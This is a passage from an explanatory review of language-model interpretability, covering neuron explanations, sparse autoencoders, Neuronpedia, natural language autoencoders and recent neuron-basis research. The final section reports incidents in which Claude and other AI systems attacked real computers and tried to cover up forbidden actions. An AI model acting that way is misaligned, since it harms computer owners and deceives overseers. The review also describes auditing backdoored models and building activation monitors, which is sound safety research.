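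The catalogue cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron. On 100 random neurons, its descriptions averaged a score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for those of a human expert who spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. The simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions and might have been biased towards them, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama model as the simulator. The machine-written descriptions still scored higher, but by a smaller margin (0.38 against 0.34).

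These scores have the same weakness as OpenAI's. Each came from 20 top texts and only five random ones, so the "2001" mistake would go undetected just as often. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that their descriptions covered only the highest activations, and concluded from early user trials that precision needed its own measure.

### Sparse autoencoders

By then many researchers had stopped cataloguing neurons. If superposition spreads each feature over many neurons, better descriptions of single neurons can only go so far, and a catalogue needs a different unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find one. In the version used by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it takes an activation vector x from one place in the model, computes a list of feature activations c, and rebuilds x from learned directions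 f₁, f₂ and so on:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

The rows of the matrix M are the same directions, so the network detects a feature and rebuilds it along one line. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the balance between the two.

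Suppose two neurons have the values (3, 4), and the SAE has directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3A + 4B and 5C rebuild this vector exactly, but the penalty is 7α for the first and 5α for the second. Training therefore favours 5C, which uses one feature instead of two. Someone looking at the neurons separately would see the first fire on A and C, and the second on B and C.

Anthropic had hoped that activation functions such as SoLU would put each feature in its own neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explained why the company gave up on that approach. In its example, there are four equally common kinds of text, each with a different correct next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the model can predict that kind's token with certainty but must split its probability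 among three tokens for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on two kinds, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives better predictions, even though there is no superposition. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and these still had polysemantic neurons.

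They then trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The SAE they studied most closely split the layer into 4,096 features, which they found much easier to interpret than the neurons. They took no position on whether the model is really built from such features or the features are just a convenient description.

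Cunningham and colleagues used OpenAI's simulation score to compare SAE features with other directions in the residual streams of small Pythia models. The features scored higher than the streams' own coordinates, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods, but their advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. Individual scores varied widely. Of the first five features in one SAE, the one described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

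Unlike the audit of neuron explanations, Cunningham and colleagues' test of causal effects gave an encouraging result. When a model completes a sentence about Alice giving Bob a snack, researchers can change the name it predicts by editing its activations. To get the same change, the team needed to edit fewer SAE features than directions from principal component analysis, one of the two statistical methods. This shows that researchers can use the features to find what matters for a task, but it doesn't show that the features' written explanations are correct.

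Researchers soon trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Claude, although later tests raised doubts about the method. Each SAE produces a large new set of unlabelled features, so the need for automated explanations grew. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) presented a system that used language models to explain millions of features from several models and types of SAE.

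### Neuronpedia

The website Neuronpedia went through the same change. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using data from Neuroscope and data and code from OpenAI. It soon became a game in which players looked at a neuron's top texts and guessed what they had in common. Scoring each guess with a language model cost Lin about $0.24, so he limited each player's daily guesses.

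Nanda liked the site but told Lin that its core problem was polysemantic neurons, which often have no single right answer. He called this "pretty insurmountable", though not fatal to the idea, and suggested a button for marking a neuron as a polysemantic mess. Hoagy Cunningham, who was then working on the SAE paper, suggested that directions would be a better unit than neurons.

The game grew to include pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. This fits with OpenAI's finding that people explained neurons better than GPT-4 did. But players chose what to submit and competed on the score, so the result is weak evidence of how well people explain a typical neuron.

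Lin closed the game in early 2024 and, with direction from the researcher Joseph Bloom, rebuilt the site around SAE features. The new site let users type in their own text and see whether a feature activated, a test Nanda had recommended for neurons.

A typical Neuronpedia page gives a feature's explanation, the tokens whose logits it raises, and how often it is active. One feature, explained as "phrases that convey detailed descriptions and analyses", raises the logits of " description", " analysis" and " account" and is active on 0.312 percent of tokens. Explanations still depend on the method that produced them. For one feature in a Llama model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the explanation "-scale", while OpenAI's o4-mini described mentions of "large-scale". A user could test which explanation is more accurate by typing in "small-scale".

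In March 2025 Lin made Neuronpedia's code open source and released its data, which covered 11 models and included over 60 million features and other directions, more than 50 million explanations and over 3 billion activations. By autumn 2026 the site hosted SAEs for much newer models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. It also offered tools to trace a model's internal steps, change its behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its activations, and turn a whole activation vector into text.

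### Natural language autoencoders

That last tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), comes from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). An NLA is a pair of models trained to translate between activations and English. The verbalizer receives the residual stream vector from one token position and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and predicts the original vector. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a closer reconstruction. OpenAI's explainer and simulator also converted activations to text and back, but they described one neuron across many texts, whereas an NLA describes the whole vector at one position.

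Both models start as copies of the model under study. Without additional training, the copies write nonsense about an activation, so the researchers first trained them on summaries that another Claude model wrote of the preceding text. The reconstructions then accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the variation between activations, and further training raised this to 60 to 80 percent.

Anthropic used NLAs to examine its Claude Opus 4.6 model before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, and the NLA's text mentioned that language well before the model began to answer. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

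They also tested whether an NLA's text describes something the model uses. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the NLA's text suggested that the model planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

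However, NLA descriptions often include made-up claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a specific source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. NLAs also take a lot of compute, since each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe. Describing the activation at every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

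Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal itself is the problem, because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a wrong account of what the activation does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth still helps reconstruction. Deleting true statements from the text harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the effect was noisy. But Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that in NLAs for the model Qwen3-8B, longer training kept improving reconstruction while the texts became less informative about the model's mathematical reasoning and about when a book was written.

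Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false statements by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true statements about the input and penalised false ones. Doing this throughout training made the texts vague. The NLAs were useful even without this step. Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's native language more accurately from the NLA's texts than from the writer's own essay.

Neuronpedia has hosted natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B since May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave the verbalizer the direction of a single SAE feature instead of a full activation. The verbalizer produced reasonable labels for some features without reading any of the texts that most activated them, but Lin and Chanin had no explanation for why this worked.

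## The return to single neurons, 2025 and 2026

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lost some of their appeal in 2025, when researchers tested them against simpler tools on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs often did worse than supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples (cited in Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which includes Nanda, also published negative results. By December 2025 it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering, the ultimate goal behind Nanda's list, to practical problems on which it could measure progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

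Arora and colleagues, at Transluce, asked whether researchers needed a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to study circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features, so a circuit made of neurons need not be larger than one made of SAE features. This leaves open whether a person can say what each neuron in the circuit does.

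### A working hypothesis

Nick Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's project to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, argued in October 2026 that people can usually understand individual neurons. By then he worked at Goodfire, an AI company that does interpretability research. In the 26,000-word *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), which he calls an informal essay and a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and gave up on neurons too soon.

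Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review. In another example, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found this circuit in 2019 and assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

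Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames weak tools and an architecture that overloaded the later layers. He retrained the model with more recent architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarse neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the large ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons led to superposition, neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things rather than coarse categories.

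Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, doubts this inference. He points out that superposition only works well with large numbers of neurons, so he would not expect it in experiments that shrink a layer to ten neurons and retrain it. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) also provides contrary evidence from another image model, AlexNet. It found that neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, which are directions chosen to capture most of the variation in the activations. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so its architecture may partly explain this result too, but that is a guess.

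Cammarata proposes that neurons that still seem to do several things develop through a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts detecting additional things during training, each related to the last. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. Heimersheim, who rejects the essay's larger claims, thinks this is a good explanation of why some neurons represent several related concepts.

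The idea is also relevant to Anthropic's argument that a model with too few neurons predicts better if each one is polysemantic. In Anthropic's example, a neuron could fire on any two of four kinds of text and do equally well. In effect, Cammarata claims that neurons in real networks usually fire on related kinds.

His figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model. He counts the positive and negative activations of a neuron separately and calls each a pole. Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones, and about 7 percent had two related functions. He did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's project found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

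Different models, better tools and different standards each account for some of this gap. Cammarata says the share depends on how far one looks into a neuron's weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. He would treat these as offshoots of the main concept, while a stricter judge might call the neuron polysemantic. Some of the neuron's other activations seemed unrelated but turned out to come just before the word "boat". His tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

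Reactions to the essay varied widely. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because it is possible to know what most neurons mainly do and still understand very little about how they work together.

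### How many activations matter

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published its measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, each MLP block contains many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Another expert, the shared expert, processes every token.

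The first experiment tested whether weak activations matter. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations, set the other 92.2 percent to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. To restore the model's reasoning, they used double-negative activations, in which both readings of a gated neuron are negative. GLUScope had found the "again" neuron's clearest pattern in the same combination of signs.

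They also found that a neuron has most of its influence on later layers when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This partly answers the worry that neurons respond weakly to many unrelated things, because those weak responses account for little of a neuron's influence. It is less reassuring about Neuroscope's pages, because in a corpus of a billion tokens the top 3 percent of a neuron's activations still cover 30 million tokens, far more than a page can show.

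The pruning result came from one model. To see whether it holds more widely, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 of them were dense, meaning that they had no separate experts. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply:

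| Dense family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The claim that each neuron has a simple job is consistent with these numbers, but it is far from an explanation of the model. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, a full account of one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model would involve more than a quarter of a million activations at a single token.

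Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent leaves out the shared expert. With it included, the pruned model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, according to the same study. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them to stay within the same loss.

The router may also make neurons look simpler than they are. Neurons in experts seem unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. No one has yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives. inneratom-ai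 invited Goodfire to respond and announced a study to test Cammarata's figure of 90 percent.

### Grouping a neuron's activations by what they do

Neuroscope's users judged a neuron by whether the texts that activated it most looked alike. Tigges and colleagues objected that this judgment depends on what the reader counts as one concept. They looked instead at the neuron's role in the model, tracing which earlier neurons caused a given activation and which later neurons it affected. They then grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes".

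Two texts about different subjects can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most of the neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, and the others had only a few. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

A method that sorts activations into tidy groups might also find such groups along meaningless directions, just as annotators had found patterns along random directions in BERT. The Goodfire team therefore included random directions as baselines, and still concluded that neurons are the basic units of the model's computation.

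To describe the neurons, the team used AI agents that ran experiments on each one and then wrote a short text about it. Four tests checked whether these texts were any good:

- **Detection:** a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Mode classification:** the judge had to tell a neuron's modes apart.
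- **Simulation:** the judge predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the predictions replaced the real values. They undid 73 percent of the restorable damage from removing the neuron.
- **Input synthesis:** the judge wrote new texts meant to activate the neuron. Some produced higher activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation score is a percentage of the best result possible under the test's conditions. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible result undid 8 of them, a score of 73 percent would mean that the simulated values undid about 5.8 units. The test resembles the stricter one that OpenAI tried on some neurons, but it covers only strong activations, so the score is not comparable with OpenAI's average correlation.

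Detection against random text is easier to pass. The false explanation "the years 2000 and 2001" would score well on it for the same reason as in OpenAI's scoring. Input synthesis shows that a description includes something that strongly activates the neuron, but the description may also include things that do not.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by testingthewaters (2026), raised a broader doubt about the texts behind all these results. It argued that interpretability is most useful where a model does something unexpected, so explanations should be tested on unusual inputs, such as gibberish, tokens that make models misbehave, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and puzzles whose rules the model must work out from the prompt. It also proposed judging an explanation by whether it reveals more about the model's behaviour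 than reading the prompt would. The concern is the same as in the BERT experiment, but the stakes are higher because a neuron that is easy to describe on ordinary web text could behave differently in an attack.

Goodfire has put its descriptions to public use in an online neuron atlas. Like Neuroscope, it lets readers look up individual neurons.

### Reading what a neuron writes

Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, made a related argument in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire.

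Nanda's method, multiplying w_out by the unembedding matrix, ignores what later layers do. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how a small change to the residual stream at one layer alters the residual stream at the end of the model. Averaging it over many token positions gives a matrix J for each layer, and the scores for a neuron are then

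scores = U × J × w_out

where U is the unembedding matrix. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, a neuron adds (1, 0), and the logit of "John" is twice the second number. Read directly, the neuron has no effect on "John". But if later layers typically add 0.5 to the second number for every 1 in the first, the neuron's contribution becomes (1, 0.5) by the end, and the logit of "John" rises by 1.

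Because J is an average, it can be wrong about a particular text, and some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. To reduce the noise, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) sorted the activations into clusters, computed a matrix for each, and gave little weight to clusters that produced poor readings. Another version, the R-lens, computes the derivatives differently to get better readings in early layers. Neuron Lens, an online database of neurons, uses the R-lens.

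Shone and Dunlap's main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper), although its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. Transluce's automated description does not mention the name.

The neuron's gate is open only when its value is negative, so it adds a positive multiple of −w_out. Here too, a reader who looked up the tokens that w_out promotes without checking the sign would mistake tokens the neuron suppresses for tokens it promotes.

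To see how common real mixtures are, Shone and Dunlap sampled cases and checked whether the neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. It did in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. This test covers only outputs, so a neuron that passes it can still fire on many unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron does. The lens may also miss part of the output. Gurnee and colleagues designed it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, and they think a much larger volume of automatic processing lies beneath these concepts.

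Whether the "John" neuron is monosemantic depends on the test. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five tests that researchers use, including whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays a single causal role, and argues that a unit can pass one and fail another. The "John" neuron does not fire on a coherent set of inputs, but it arguably plays a single causal role. Some of the dispute between Goodfire and its critics is about which test to use, but some is about how models compute.

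Facts are the hardest case. Heimersheim thinks language models look up more facts, and do more independent computations overall, than they have neurons. He sees no way to do that with monosemantic neurons alone, so he expects the computation to be spread across neurons in superposition. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread out, since making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If that holds widely, a model could store many facts as combinations of understandable parts, without a separate neuron for each fact.

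Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two. She expects models to compress features in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not in their MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. As further evidence she cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components. In its results, the MLP blocks had fewer active components than neurons, whereas superposition should produce more.

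Shone and Dunlap also tested the objection that the meaning of a direction changes from layer to layer. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that each output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This would make neurons in different layers much easier to compare.

### Neurons as tools

Doubts about SAEs had come from practical tests, so neurons needed to be tested in similar ways. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick neurons by their top texts, automated descriptions and J-lens readings.

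The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also often done worse than supervised methods. Neurons have the advantage that they come with the model and need no labels or further training. They compared better with trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, where adding a neuron's w_out to the residual stream worked about as well as using vectors from those methods.

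Neurons also helped with auditing. Shone and Dunlap took models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to have hidden flaws, and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Some models had backdoors, behaviours that only a certain trigger sets off. Others had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow task, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour and suggested that fine-tuning mostly reuses what neurons already did.

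Shone and Dunlap used the same approach to test "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They examined models that were supposed to have forgotten hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden the facts without removing them.

These uses fit the direction of Anthropic's interpretability team. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes the team's move away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms and towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Another is a series of incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators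 needed to know why. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had also proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate activations into text had made more progress, and Anthropic was already building monitors on them, although the team did not yet trust them as a main line of defence.
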